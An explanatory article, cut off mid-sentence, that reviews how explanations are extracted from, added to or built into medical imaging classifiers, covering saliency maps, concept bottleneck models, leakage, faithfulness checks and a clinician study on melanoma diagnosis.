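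*Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) covers more than 4,000 patients from four international cohorts. Tumours in direct contact with fat cells were more common among the patients whom deep learning had classed as high-risk. The range of cohorts matters because both groups of patients in the 2021 study came from one Austrian institution, where a local quirk could have been mistaken for a sign of disease. The scores also rose with conventional warning signs, including poor differentiation, spread to the lymph nodes and dead tissue within the tumour, so the fat sign adds to the signs pathologists already use rather than replacing them.

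Words may still not capture everything the networks detect. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* warns that a cluster can contain several different patterns, so there may be no precise definition that fits every patch. "Tumour next to fat" then describes only what most of the patches share. A pathologist who applies this description strictly will miss some patches that the network scores highly and include others that the network does not.

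### What remains to be explained

A network that relies entirely on a shortcut is a counterexample to the 2018 claim. A truthful explanation of the Mount Sinai classifier's answers would mention the scanner or the urgency of the order, and extra training on sentences would not make either one a reason to diagnose a fracture. A text generator attached to such a network might still describe the fracture correctly, but the classifier's score would not have been based on the fracture.

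Networks that mix shortcuts with findings are probably more common, and the claim is partly true for them. They encode and use some findings, but an explanation that lists only those findings overstates their contribution. The error is likely to be worst when the shortcut and the findings disagree, for example when a patient with a healthy lung still has a drain from earlier treatment.

None of these studies found shortcuts in a network that had beaten specialists on the same images. The Mount Sinai classifier was far below expert level, the skin networks and the dermatologists were tested on different images, and the chest X-ray studies didn't directly compare their networks with specialists. The Adelaide detector did outperform radiologists, but it passed the matching test. The studies therefore show that a good AUC doesn't establish that a network has learned the findings, but they are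 weaker evidence of how often expert-level networks rely on shortcuts.

An unnamed sign weakens the claim less, because the network has still learned something medical that the diagnosis or prognosis depends on, so there is a feature to extract. But engineers can't extract it the way Gale and colleagues proposed, by training a reader on labels that doctors already know how to give. A reader trained to report the T category would probably describe tumour next to fat as deep invasion. That description would often be true, but it would miss what distinguishes one T3 patient from another.

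Engineers who want the network's actual reason have to start from its features, collect images that share one, and ask experts to describe it. A pathologist can then confirm that a slide shows tumour cells beside fat but, unlike with an established finding, doesn't know from experience how much that should worry the patient. Until clinical studies measure this, the pathologist has to take the sign's importance on trust.

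## How are explanations extracted, added or built in?

Pathologists had to study the colon-cancer network's features cluster by cluster to describe what it had found. Developers who want familiar clinical terms next to a score usually want a quicker method. They can extract an explanation from the finished network without changing it, extend the network by training a new part on its frozen encoder, or build in the clinical findings by training on them from the start. These methods differ in how much of the 2018 claim must be true for them to work.

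| | Extraction | Extension | Building in |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the network | It stays as it is | The encoder stays frozen and gets a new final part | Engineers train it on findings as well as diagnoses |
| What has to be true beforehand | The network uses something people can recognise | A simple reader can recover the findings from the encoder | The findings are visible and somebody can label them |
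| Labels for findings | Usually none | About 100 images per finding, sometimes none | Most training images, or reports that mention the findings |
| Cost in accuracy | None | From almost none to large | From a gain to a large loss |
| Typical failure | The explanation gives the wrong place or the wrong name | The finding scores carry other information | The same, and rare findings have too few labels |

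The sentence writer in the hip study is an extension, but the diagnosis would stay the same even if every sentence it wrote were wrong. Later extensions instead derive the diagnosis from the findings.

### Reading the network as it is

Saliency maps are the most common form of extraction. Grad-CAM, for example, takes the activation maps of a late layer, multiplies each by how strongly the diagnosis score responds to it, and adds them up. It needs no labels for findings and can't affect the diagnosis.

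Researchers tested seven such methods on chest X-rays by comparing them with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of abnormality or device, and three others outlined them independently, to show how closely experts agree. The main measure was overlap, the area two outlines share divided by the area they cover together. If two outlines of 100 pixels each share 50 pixels, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The second measure was whether the brightest point of the map fell inside the outline.

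Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap was 24% worse than the radiologists', and its rate of placing the brightest point on the abnormality was 29% worse. The gaps were largest for lung lesions, at 76% and 66%. Maps did worse on small or irregular abnormalities, which is a serious weakness if hard cases depend on details such as a fine fracture line. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), however, Grad-CAM's overlap was more than twice the radiologists', presumably because even experts disagree about where consolidation ends.

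The network recognised tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's brightest point fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Either the network detects devices from something else in the picture, or the map doesn't accurately show what the network used. The researchers acknowledge that their benchmark can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

The same ambiguity affects *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025), which applied Grad-CAM and two methods that hide parts of the image, LIME and SHAP, to a network that sorts chest X-rays into six classes. One radiologist rated the explanations for 40 X-rays with cancer and 20 healthy ones from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). Most explanations from all three methods scored 0, often because they highlighted clear lung or areas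 outside the lungs. The methods also tended to rank different pixels as most important, so they can't all be accurate. But if the network relied on a marker at the edge of the film, an accurate map would also score 0.

Rafferty and colleagues call the classifier high-performing. It had an F1 score of 0.74 out of 1, which combines precision (the share of its positive calls that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). No radiologist read the same images for comparison, so the study provides little evidence about networks that perform at expert level.

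### Attaching names without retraining

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, try to name what a map only locates, while leaving the classifier untouched. Their method, language-anchored decomposition, works in three steps:

- A language model proposes 25 short phrases for each class, such as "drusen-like structures" (yellow deposits in the retina) for macular degeneration.
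- A second model, trained to match images with text, scores how well each phrase fits each region of the picture. A small red circle drawn on the image directs it to the region.
- The method looks for the pattern of activations that goes with each phrase, by rebuilding the frozen encoder's activations from the phrase scores.

If $A$ holds the activations, with a row for each region and a column for each channel, and $S$ holds the phrase scores, the last step finds the non-negative patterns $W$ that minimise

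$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - S W^{\top} \rVert_F^2$$

Suppose a channel has an activation of 5 in one region and 0 in another. "Bright flecks" scores 1 and 0 in those regions, and "dilated vessels" scores 0 and 1. The best fit for this channel gives "bright flecks" a value of 5 and "dilated vessels" a value of 0. The method therefore keeps a phrase only if the encoder responds where the phrase applies.

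The method worked best on photographs of the retina, where removing its top concepts disrupted predictions more than removing those of any rival method (0.954 against 0.863 for the next best, where higher is better). On magnified photographs of skin lesions, the score was only 0.418. Most of the named concepts there lay on the lesion's border or the surrounding skin, so removing them left the pigment pattern inside intact. The method also transferred poorly to a vision transformer, the type of network that includes DINOv3, where its concept maps were diffuse and often covered the background.

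The percentage next to each phrase is its share of the rebuilt activations, not of the diagnosis. In the earlier two-unit example, displacement has an activation of 8 and darkness one of 0.9, so displacement would be listed at about 90% even though its weight in the diagnosis is 0. The removal test checks whether the concepts as a group affect the diagnosis, but not whether they are named correctly. When Akash and colleagues replaced the phrase scores with freely learned numbers, the removal score on everyday photographs fell from 0.902 to 0.507, so the phrases do affect which patterns the method finds. A harder test would be to supply phrases for the wrong disease and see whether the method rejects them.

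### Rebuilding the last step from findings

An extension can make the findings part of the decision. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) presents the best-known design, which keeps the encoder and replaces the final step.

For each finding, the engineers use 50 pairs of images with and without it to fit a concept vector $c_i$ to the frozen activations. They then project the activations $f(x)$ of every image onto each vector to get a score for the finding:

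$$s_i(x) = \frac{f(x)\cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i \rVert^2}$$

A second linear classifier computes the diagnosis from these scores alone. Its training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(w\cdot s(x)+b,\;y)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{N_c K}\left(\alpha\lVert w\rVert_1 + (1-\alpha)\lVert w\rVert_2^2\right)$$

where $y$ is the true diagnosis, $N_c$ the number of findings and $K$ the number of classes. The second term penalises large weights and pushes many of them to zero, so that each diagnosis rests on few findings. If the result is less accurate than the original network, the engineers fix this classifier in place and train a residual on the raw activations to correct its errors. The hybrid's score is the sum of the two:

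$$\left(w\cdot s(x)+b\right) + \left(w_r\cdot f(x)+b_r\right)$$

For example, a skin lesion might produce activations $(3, 1, 2)$. The concept vector for a blue-whitish veil is $(1, 0, 0)$ and the one for irregular streaks is $(0, 1, 0)$, so the finding scores are 3 and 1. With weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and $b = -2$, the total is 0.9, which gives a 71% probability of melanoma. Adding a residual with weights $(0, 0, -0.6)$ and $b_r = 0$ lowers the total by 1.2 to −0.3, and the probability falls to 43%. The explanation still lists two signs of melanoma, but the prediction is now "benign" because the residual uses the third activation, which doesn't correspond to a named finding.

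The residual's contribution therefore roughly measures how far the 2018 claim holds. If the network's accuracy comes from the listed findings, the residual should add little. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried eight findings on two collections of skin lesions. They used a network trained on the first collection, and for the second they fitted a new final layer to the same encoder. The figures are AUCs.

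| Collection | Full activations | Eight findings | Findings plus residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The eight findings keep 97% of the performance above chance (0.5) on the first collection and 74% on the second. Adding the residual recovers most of the rest, although the gain on ISIC is uncertain (0.065, with a standard error of 0.056 on the hybrid's score). The weights also agree with the textbooks, as the TCAV scores of Lucieri and colleagues did.

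A large residual doesn't prove that the network lacks the findings, because the list of concepts may be too short. It probably was on a task with 100 classes of everyday objects, where a bank of 170 concepts reached 52% accuracy and the original network reached 70%. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) deals with short lists by drawing the concepts from the encoder's activations and having a multimodal model name them, but those names may be wrong.

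A small residual can also mislead, because the engineers fit it last and it captures only what the findings can't explain. If rulers usually appear next to melanomas and the vector for "irregular streaks" also picks up rulers, the rulers' effect on the prediction is counted as the effect of streaks. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes a variant in which a single classifier receives both the finding scores and the raw activations. The findings are no longer fitted first, so their weights could shrink to zero without any loss of accuracy.

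### A bottleneck made of meaningless scores

A more basic problem is that a bottleneck can need no residual even when its scores are meaningless. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept vectors with random ones and found that accuracy approached that of the full network as they added more. On the same 100-class task, bottlenecks with real concepts did only marginally better than random ones of the same size.

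The final classifier does this by undoing the mixture. Suppose an image has activations $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, and the bottleneck outputs $2a + b = 7$ as "veil" and $a + b = 4$ as "streaks". Subtracting the second score from the first gives $a$, and subtracting $a$ from the second gives $b$. The classifier can therefore diagnose as well as before, although both names are meaningless. In general, if the activations vary in only $m$ independent directions, $m$ random scores are enough to recover them.

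Eight findings can't recover everything in a large network, but a melanoma classifier may need little of it. If neural collapse has drawn each class towards its average, almost any direction separates the two averages to some extent. Each vector may also partly represent melanoma in general, as may have happened with those of Lucieri and colleagues. Before treating the residual as evidence for the 2018 claim, researchers should repeat the experiment with eight random vectors and with vectors for findings irrelevant to melanoma. The accuracy the real findings add over these controls would be a better measure than the residual alone.

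Schmalwasser and colleagues also show how an accurate bottleneck can mislead a reader. They used artificial pictures of single objects, each with a shape, a colour and a texture that together determine its class. Concept vectors learned from abstract patterns instead of objects were 98% accurate on the patterns but 77% on the objects. The final classifier still sorted every object correctly, because it had learned to compensate for the wrong concepts. When the researchers instead applied the correct rule to the same concept scores, only 21% of the answers were right. A doctor who reads "veil present, streaks absent" would be misled in the same way, because doctors also apply the rule they learned in training.

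Medical extensions run this risk whenever the labelled findings come from another hospital or collection, as they did for the skin lesions. The researchers propose a warning sign that requires no finding labels for the new images. Train a classifier to tell the two collections apart, and from its error rate $\epsilon$ compute

$$d = 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$$

The value of $d$ is 0 if the collections are indistinguishable and 2 if the classifier separates them perfectly. Apart from terms for sample size and for any disagreement about what a finding means, the error on the new images is at most the error on the old ones plus $d/2$. In the experiments with artificial pictures, the correlation between $d$ and the actual errors was above 0.9. The bound guarantees little for collections that are easy to tell apart, because at $d = 2$ it allows every answer to be wrong. The Mount Sinai networks could distinguish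 even scanners almost perfectly.

### What an extension makes possible

An engineer can edit the new diagnosis because it depends on named scores. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained bottlenecks on misleading sets of photographs, such as one in which every picture of a table also showed a dog. They then set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and rescaled the other weights. Averaged over ten such cases, accuracy on pictures without the misleading object rose from 66% to 75%. With the residual attached, the same edit raised accuracy only from 66% to 71%, because the residual still carried information about the misleading object. In medicine, an engineer could remove "ruler" or "chest drain" in the same way if the list of concepts includes it.

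DDxBasis, the classifier by Huang and colleagues that adds up 144 learned patterns, has no residual at all. For each pattern $u$, it computes a presence $g_u$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by a fixed weight $W_{uk} \geq 0$ for class $k$. The class score is

$$\ell_k(x) = \sum_u g_u(x)\,W_{uk} + b_k$$

Grouping the patterns' contributions doesn't change their total. The groups form scales whose two ends favour different diagnoses, and a doctor sees only the few that matter most for the case. Across five datasets, the classifier was on average 12 points more accurate than a linear classifier on the last layer of the same frozen encoder.

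The missing residual isn't evidence for the 2018 claim, because the patterns have no fixed clinical meaning. Training selects whatever patterns help with the diagnosis, and a text-trained model generates candidate names for them afterwards. Still, some of the scales are informative. One put five stages in the growth of a white blood cell roughly in order (rank correlation 0.87), although the training labels had merged them into two classes. Another responded to the position in which a chest X-ray was taken, which is a likely shortcut.

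DDxBasis and the post-hoc bottleneck both explain a new classifier, so their explanations don't apply to the original one that a hospital may already use. The hospital could switch to the new classifier, but that would require new clinical tests and lose part of the saving that made the 2018 proposal attractive.

### Training on findings from the start

When engineers train both steps of a concept bottleneck model together (image to findings, findings to diagnosis), they minimise

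$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{diagnosis}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{findings}}$$

so that $\lambda$ sets how much the findings matter compared with the diagnosis. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested the design on knee X-rays, with 36,369 data points and ten labelled findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The models predicted the grade of arthritis about as accurately as standard networks.

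The same experiment bears on the 2018 claim, because the researchers also trained linear probes to read the findings from standard networks. The probes made larger errors than the bottleneck models, so the findings were harder to read from networks trained on the grade alone than from networks trained on the findings themselves, even though doctors base the grade on such findings. The standard networks may still have encoded the findings, since a linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

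When findings are built into a classifier, it is easy to test which ones the diagnosis depends on. *Knee-xRAI* (2026), a system for the same grades, identified 88% of the most severe cases, but none when its developers withheld the joint-space measurement. For the next grade down, the share fell from 76% to 19%. The system also reports bone spurs, but its agreement with human labels for them was modest (an average kappa of 0.38 over four sites, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A doctor who sees spurs and joint space listed together might not realise how much more the diagnosis depends on joint space.

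Building explanations into a model can also improve its accuracy. Rafferty and colleagues asked a radiologist to list the terms that support each of six chest diagnoses, which took about 20 minutes and produced 17 findings. A program then searched the existing reports for those terms, so nobody had to label images by hand. The resulting model had an F1 score of 0.866, compared with 0.740 for the standard network. The radiologist also judged its explanations fully relevant for all the healthy X-rays and most of those with cancer.

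Two details weaken the comparison. The standard network's F1 is higher than 0.643, the average of its precision (0.555) and recall (0.731). That can't happen if all three figures cover the same classes with the same weights, so the paper must have averaged them differently. Some of the findings also restate the diagnosis, so they don't explain it. The only finding for cardiomegaly, the medical term for an enlarged heart, is "enlarged heart".

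### Correcting a finding

A doctor who disagrees with a finding can change it and let the model recompute the diagnosis. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2021), a review of explanation methods, reports that such corrections improved performance in the knee experiment. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) replaced every wrong finding in their cancer models with the right one to measure the most that corrections could achieve. The AUC for diagnosis rose from 0.825 to 0.836 for breast masses, from 0.767 to 0.801 for breast calcifications, and from 0.764 to 0.903 for lung nodules.

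The large gain for lung nodules probably overstates the benefit. In that dataset, both the malignancy label and most of the findings come from radiologists' ratings of the same scans. The corrected findings may therefore predict the radiologists' opinion better than they predict cancer. The experiment also assumes that the doctor knows which findings are wrong.

### When a score carries more than its finding

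Corrections work as intended only if each score represents its finding and nothing else. The review by Salahuddin and colleagues cites evidence that bottleneck scores also carry other information, a problem called leakage.

Suppose a model has a single score for "spiculated mass" and reports the finding whenever the score exceeds 0.5. During training, it learns to give spiculated cancers a score of 0.9 and harmless spiculated masses a score of 0.7. The finding is right every time, and a final step with a threshold of 0.8 also gets every diagnosis right. But the doctor sees "spiculated" in both cases and can't tell why only one is cancer. If the model misses the spikes on a harmless mass and the doctor corrects the score to 1, the diagnosis changes to cancer.

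How much the model gains from this trick depends on $\lambda$. With the usual error measure, a score of 0.7 for a finding that is present adds 0.36 to the error, whereas 0.99 adds only 0.01. This difference counts heavily in training when $\lambda$ is large and hardly at all when it is small. For its joint models, *Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a $\lambda$ of 1 for knees but 0.01 for a bird-recognition task.

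Engineers can prevent this kind of leakage by training the two steps separately, with the second learning from true yes-or-no labels, as Rafferty and colleagues did. The diagnosis then can't depend on the difference between scores of 0.7 and 0.9 unless that difference also means something for real findings. However, the second step loses any useful information that the findings don't capture. A simple check for leakage is to replace a model's scores with yes-or-no answers and measure how much accuracy it loses.

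### How few labels are enough?

Labelling findings is the main expense of building in, so several groups have tried to do it with fewer labels. Ma and Gilhuijs compared three approaches: labelling the findings for only some patients, adding prior knowledge about how common each finding is in cancers and harmless lesions, and using no labels but asking a report-trained model whether each finding is present. When 10% of patients had labels, the average AUCs for the findings were:

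| Lesions | Labels only | Labels and prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.619 | 0.741 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.650 | 0.787 |
| Lung nodules | 0.597 | 0.642 |

The report-trained models scored around 0.50, no better than chance. Training a model on clinical text evidently doesn't guarantee that it can recognise fine details of a tumour on request. The shortage of labels did little harm to diagnosis, and the models performed close to a standard network with the same encoder.

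The prior knowledge wasn't free. In the main version, Ma and Gilhuijs calculated the frequencies from finding labels for all the training patients, and using broad clinical knowledge instead gave lower AUCs for the breast findings. The improvement may also partly reflect the diagnosis. Most of it came from setting the starting weight of each finding according to how strongly it indicates cancer:

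$$w_k = \text{logit}\,P(\text{cancer}\mid\text{finding}) - \text{logit}\,P(\text{cancer}\mid\text{no finding})$$

Suppose a finding occurs in 60 of 100 cancers and 20 of 100 harmless lesions. The probability of cancer is 75% with the finding and 33% without it, so the starting weight is about 1.8. Training on diagnoses then rewards the model for raising the finding's score in every cancer, even when the finding is absent. A score that detected cancer perfectly but ignored the finding would still have an AUC of 0.71 for the finding. As with a probe, measuring the AUC separately among cancers and harmless lesions would show how much of the improvement comes from detecting the finding itself.

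In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis*, Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict findings from the frequency of each finding in each class, without finding labels for individual images. For white blood cells, its F1 score for the findings was 79%, compared with 89% for a model trained on full labels and 41% for the best model prompted with text. The cell type determines many of these findings, so a network could do well by recognising the type and listing its usual features.

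Their results for diagnosis show how much accuracy a bottleneck can lose. On a set of 200 skin lesions, a standard network had an F1 score of 95%, compared with 77% for a bottleneck trained on full finding labels and 45% for the one trained on frequencies. A different design, which uses only the most informative findings, reached 87.5% with the same frequencies. The loss therefore depends on both how well the model detects findings and how it combines them. On the blood cells, the basic bottleneck trained on frequencies lost less than four points.

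Labels from other models can also contain consistent mistakes, which do more harm than random ones. Schmalwasser and colleagues flipped a random quarter of the concept labels for their artificial pictures, and the bottleneck still learned the concepts with 98% accuracy because the mistakes cancelled out. With labels from an object-detection model, applying the correct rule to the resulting concept scores gave the right answer only 4% of the time, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. The detector's mistakes went with particular features of the pictures, so the bottleneck learned the mistakes too. A program that labelled every fracture on one hospital's scanner as "displaced" would do similar damage, however many images it processed.

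### Should medicine insist on building in?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explaining opaque models perpetuates bad practice and could seriously harm society, and that developers should design interpretable models instead. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she proposed in the version published in 2019 that nobody should use an opaque model for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. This rule would probably exclude opaque models in nearly all such cases, according to the 2021 paper.

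One argument for the rule is that a simple explanation can't be completely faithful to an opaque network. If the explanation consisted of a few findings that always predicted the network's answer, a classifier based on those findings would be just as accurate, and nobody would need the network. If the findings sometimes predicted a different answer, the explanation would be wrong in those cases.

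The 2018 claim strengthens this argument. If the hip detector's accuracy came from a few findings that a simple reader can recover, engineers could build a bottleneck on its encoder and lose almost no accuracy. Rudin's rule would then require them to use the bottleneck. They could justify keeping the original detector only to the extent that its accuracy comes from something the findings leave out, and in that case a list of findings wouldn't fully explain it.

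The evidence is mixed on the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate and need extra labels. Bottlenecks lost a great deal of accuracy on the 200 skin lesions and almost none on the knees, and the chest model appears to have improved. Existing reports can supply many of the labels. The demand for proof that no interpretable model is accurate enough is harder to defend, because a failed attempt shows only that one design didn't work. A bottleneck also makes only its second step easy to understand. A doctor can see that "spiculated" counted towards cancer, but the step from pixels to "spiculated" is as opaque as any other network and can rely on the same shortcuts.

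Where a missed diagnosis is dangerous, even a small loss of accuracy could outweigh the benefit of a clearer explanation, so developers need to measure the loss for each task. For hip fractures, this would take little extra work because Gale and colleagues already have the labels. They could train a bottleneck on those labels and compare it with the original detector on the same X-rays. The bottleneck would probably miss some subtle fractures unless someone also labelled the fracture line.

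## Is the explanation true of the decision, and does it help clinicians?

A doctor who reads "severely displaced fracture" next to a diagnosis will usually take it as the reason for the diagnosis. The phrase may describe the X-ray correctly and still not be the reason. Whether it helps the doctor make a better decision is a separate question, because a true account of how the diagnosis was reached is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

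### Faithful or only convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing faithful explanations, which represent the model's actual reasoning, with merely plausible ones. They wrote about language systems, but one of their examples matches the design of the hip study. In that example, a separate component trained on human-written explanations generates text about a model's decision. They say such text tends to be plausible but is not guaranteed to be faithful. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge believes it reflects how a model predicted reoffending.

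Hendricks, Akata and colleagues had made a similar distinction in computer vision in *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016). They separated introspection, which explains how a network reached its answer, from justification, which explains how the visible evidence fits that answer. If a network identifies a bird as a western grebe, "because filter 2 has a high activation" is introspection and "because it has red eyes" is justification. They chose to produce justifications, which they expected to be more useful to non-experts.

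Their sentence writer learned from photographs of 200 bird species, each with descriptions written by people. Training rewarded it for matching those descriptions, and also for sentences that identify the species. If $\tilde{w}$ is the sentence and $C$ the true species, the second reward is

$$R_D(\tilde{w}) = p(C \mid \tilde{w})$$

This reward is the probability that another network, which is given only the sentence, assigns to the right species. "Red eye" therefore gets a higher reward than "white bird with grey wings", which fits many species. Neither reward depends on how the bird classifier works, so the same sentence could be generated for a classifier that recognised grebes by the water behind them.

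The sentence writer also receives the classifier's answer, which helps it choose likely words. If the picture could show either a red eye or a red eyebrow, the predicted species can resolve the ambiguity. But when the classifier is wrong, its answer pushes the sentence towards features of the wrong species. If a medical classifier wrongly answered "malignant", the sentence writer could describe a spiculated edge that isn't there. The sentence writer that Gale and colleagues attached to the hip detector doesn't receive the diagnosis, so it avoids this particular fault.

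*Attentive Explanations* (2016) presents a system meant to combine the two kinds of explanation. It maps where the network's attention fell when it chose an answer and when it generated the justification, so a reader can at least see whether the two maps differ. *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets* (2021) concludes that people understand justifications but that they leave out the causal part.

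### A correct sentence beside an unrelated decision

Suppose that a hip classifier's encoder ends in two features. One measures the step in the bone. The other responds to the grainy images of a portable scanner, which this hospital uses for patients who are too badly hurt to move. The final layer computes

$$0.2 \times \text{step} + 2 \times \text{grain} - 3$$

and turns the result into a probability of fracture. A sentence writer, trained on a radiologist's descriptions, has learned to use the step and ignore the grain.

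| Patient | Step | Grain | Probability of fracture | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced fracture, portable scanner | 3 | 2 | 83% | Severely displaced fracture |
| Displaced fracture, ordinary scanner | 3 | 0 | 8% | Severely displaced fracture |
| Intact hip, portable scanner | 0 | 2 | 73% | No fracture |

For the first patient, the diagnosis and the sentence are both right, and a doctor who checks the X-ray will see the displacement. But the scanner adds 4 points to the score and the bone only 0.6. The problem shows only in the other two patients. The doctors who rated the hip study's sentences saw no intact hips, so they could not have noticed a mismatch like the third patient's.

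Training encourages this mismatch because it rewards the sentence writer for giving a high probability to the radiologist's words, without using the classifier's score. Describing the first patient's image as "grainy, from a portable scanner" would give the main reason for the score, but training would penalise the sentence writer for it.

The hip detector's design shows, without any experiment, that the sentences carry no information about how the detector's final step weighs the features. The sentence writer uses the activations from before that step, so setting all the final step's weights to zero would give every hip the same score but leave the sentences unchanged. The sentences may still name something that the detector relies on, but only a test of the detector itself can establish that.

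### Are human reports any better?

Gale and colleagues anticipated this objection. They wrote that a radiologist's description is also "often post-hoc", but that doctors are satisfied with it and can check it against the conclusion and the image. They argued that machine-written reports should be held to the same standard.

This point has some merit, because human reasons are less consistent than people who argue against machines tend to assume. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked clinicians to diagnose skin lesions and choose from a list the signs that supported each diagnosis. They measured the overlap between two clinicians' choices on a scale from 0 to 1, where two people who each choose two signs and share one of them score 0.5. The average was 0.28. Some pairs must also have disagreed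 about the diagnosis, which would lower the figure, but clinicians evidently don't all give the same reasons for the same image.

But the comparison leaves out much of what makes a human report useful. A surgeon who doubts a report can call the radiologist and ask whether the dark line might be a fold of skin. The radiologist can look again, explain what else supports the diagnosis, or withdraw it. In *A Survey on Deep Learning and Explainability for Automatic Report Generation*, Messina, Pino and colleagues (2020) write that one reason to prefer a radiologist, even to a highly accurate machine, is the chance to understand the reasoning. The hip study's sentence writer has a fixed template and can't answer questions or take responsibility. A radiologist answers for a mistaken report, but Chanda and colleagues note that responsibility for a machine-assisted diagnosis stays with the clinician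 who uses it.

Machines also make different mistakes from doctors. Doctors learn from experience how their colleagues' reports go wrong. The original hip reports, for example, tended to leave out the character of the fracture. That experience wouldn't prepare them for a detector that outperforms radiologists overall but misses a plainly displaced fracture and may be unreliable in patients with Paget's disease. Doctors accept after-the-fact reasons from each other, which is a good argument for writing machine explanations in the same language, but it hardly justifies skipping the test of whether the reasons are true.

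### Checks that an unfaithful explanation would fail

Asking doctors whether an explanation seems right can't test whether it is true of the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would have to understand the model already, and so wouldn't need one. They also reject comparison with human labels, because an explanation has to account for the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a check is useful only if it could refute the explanation.

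The easiest check is to compare the sentences with the classifier's answers on the cases it gets wrong. In the table, the classifier scores the intact hip at 73% for a fracture, while the sentence reports none. A sentence that contradicts the diagnosis can't be the reason for it. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the same misleading activations might cause errors in both the classifier and the sentence generator. Gale and colleagues compared their sentences with a radiologist's labels and judgement but not with the classifier's answers, although they had everything needed to do so.

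Another check is to remove the finding the sentence cites and see whether the diagnosis changes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two versions of this check that other researchers use. The first tests whether the explanation is comprehensive, in which case the answer should change when the cited evidence is removed. The second tests whether it is sufficient, in which case the answer should stay the same when only the cited evidence remains. For the first patient, "severely displaced" fails both tests. Setting the step to zero lowers the probability of fracture only from 83% to 73%, and keeping the step while removing the grain lowers it to 8%.

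Chanda and colleagues ran a check of this kind on their skin-lesion system. They scrambled the pixels that a heat map marked as important, measured how much the system's score changed, and concluded that the explanations were faithful. But scrambling a patch removes everything in it, so if a grey pattern and an ink mark lie in the same place, the result can't show which one affected the score. The check is therefore better evidence that an explanation points to the right location than that it names the right feature.

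Another test is to spoil the classifier and check whether the explanations change. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites a 2018 result by Adebayo and colleagues, who argued that a method can't be explaining a model if its output stays the same after the model's weights are randomised. For the hip detector, an engineer could train a copy on X-rays with shuffled labels, so that it learned nothing reliable about fractures, and then train a new sentence writer on that copy. The sentence writer has to be new because the old one would produce nonsense on the changed activations, and the original explanations would then pass the test for a trivial reason.

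The hip study did not compare its sentences with ones from a spoiled detector or an untrained one. Either comparison would show whether the sentences depend on what the detector learned about fractures. Schmalwasser and colleagues ran a similar test on bottlenecks, using random concept vectors. Worse sentences from the spoiled detector would be encouraging, but they would show only that the original detector had encoded something useful, not that it used that information in its diagnosis.

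No explanation will pass every check in every case. Anything short enough to read leaves out part of what the model computes, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that someone can always find an input where the explanation and the model diverge. They propose measuring how faithful an explanation is for a given task or type of input, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. For a hip detector, a useful result might be that "displaced" accounts for most of the score in ordinary bone and little of it in diseased bone. Jacovi and Goldberg would apply the same checks to models designed to be interpretable, which Rudin prefers, because they think the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing too.

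### Do clinicians decide better with explanations?

Even a perfect score on these checks wouldn't show that explanations help users. Explanations can also help without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would do better as a result, although the highlights don't reflect the system's reasoning.

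Chanda and colleagues ran one of the larger studies of clinicians. They built their system to detect signs of melanoma from a list that dermatologists use, and to diagnose melanoma if it detects at least two. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 81%, compared with 80% for the same type of network trained without the signs.

The 116 clinicians who took part diagnosed lesions first on their own, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named the signs and outlined them on the image.

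| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The system's diagnosis clearly improved accuracy. The explanation added 0.9 points, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.34$). It did raise the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%.

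Ideally, an explanation would make clinicians agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. Here agreement rose for both, although the rise on wrong answers was within the range of chance ($p = 0.126$). It is possible to estimate what plain deference would have done. Suppose the system was right on 81% of the study's images, and the explanations made clinicians 2.4 points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Their accuracy would change by about

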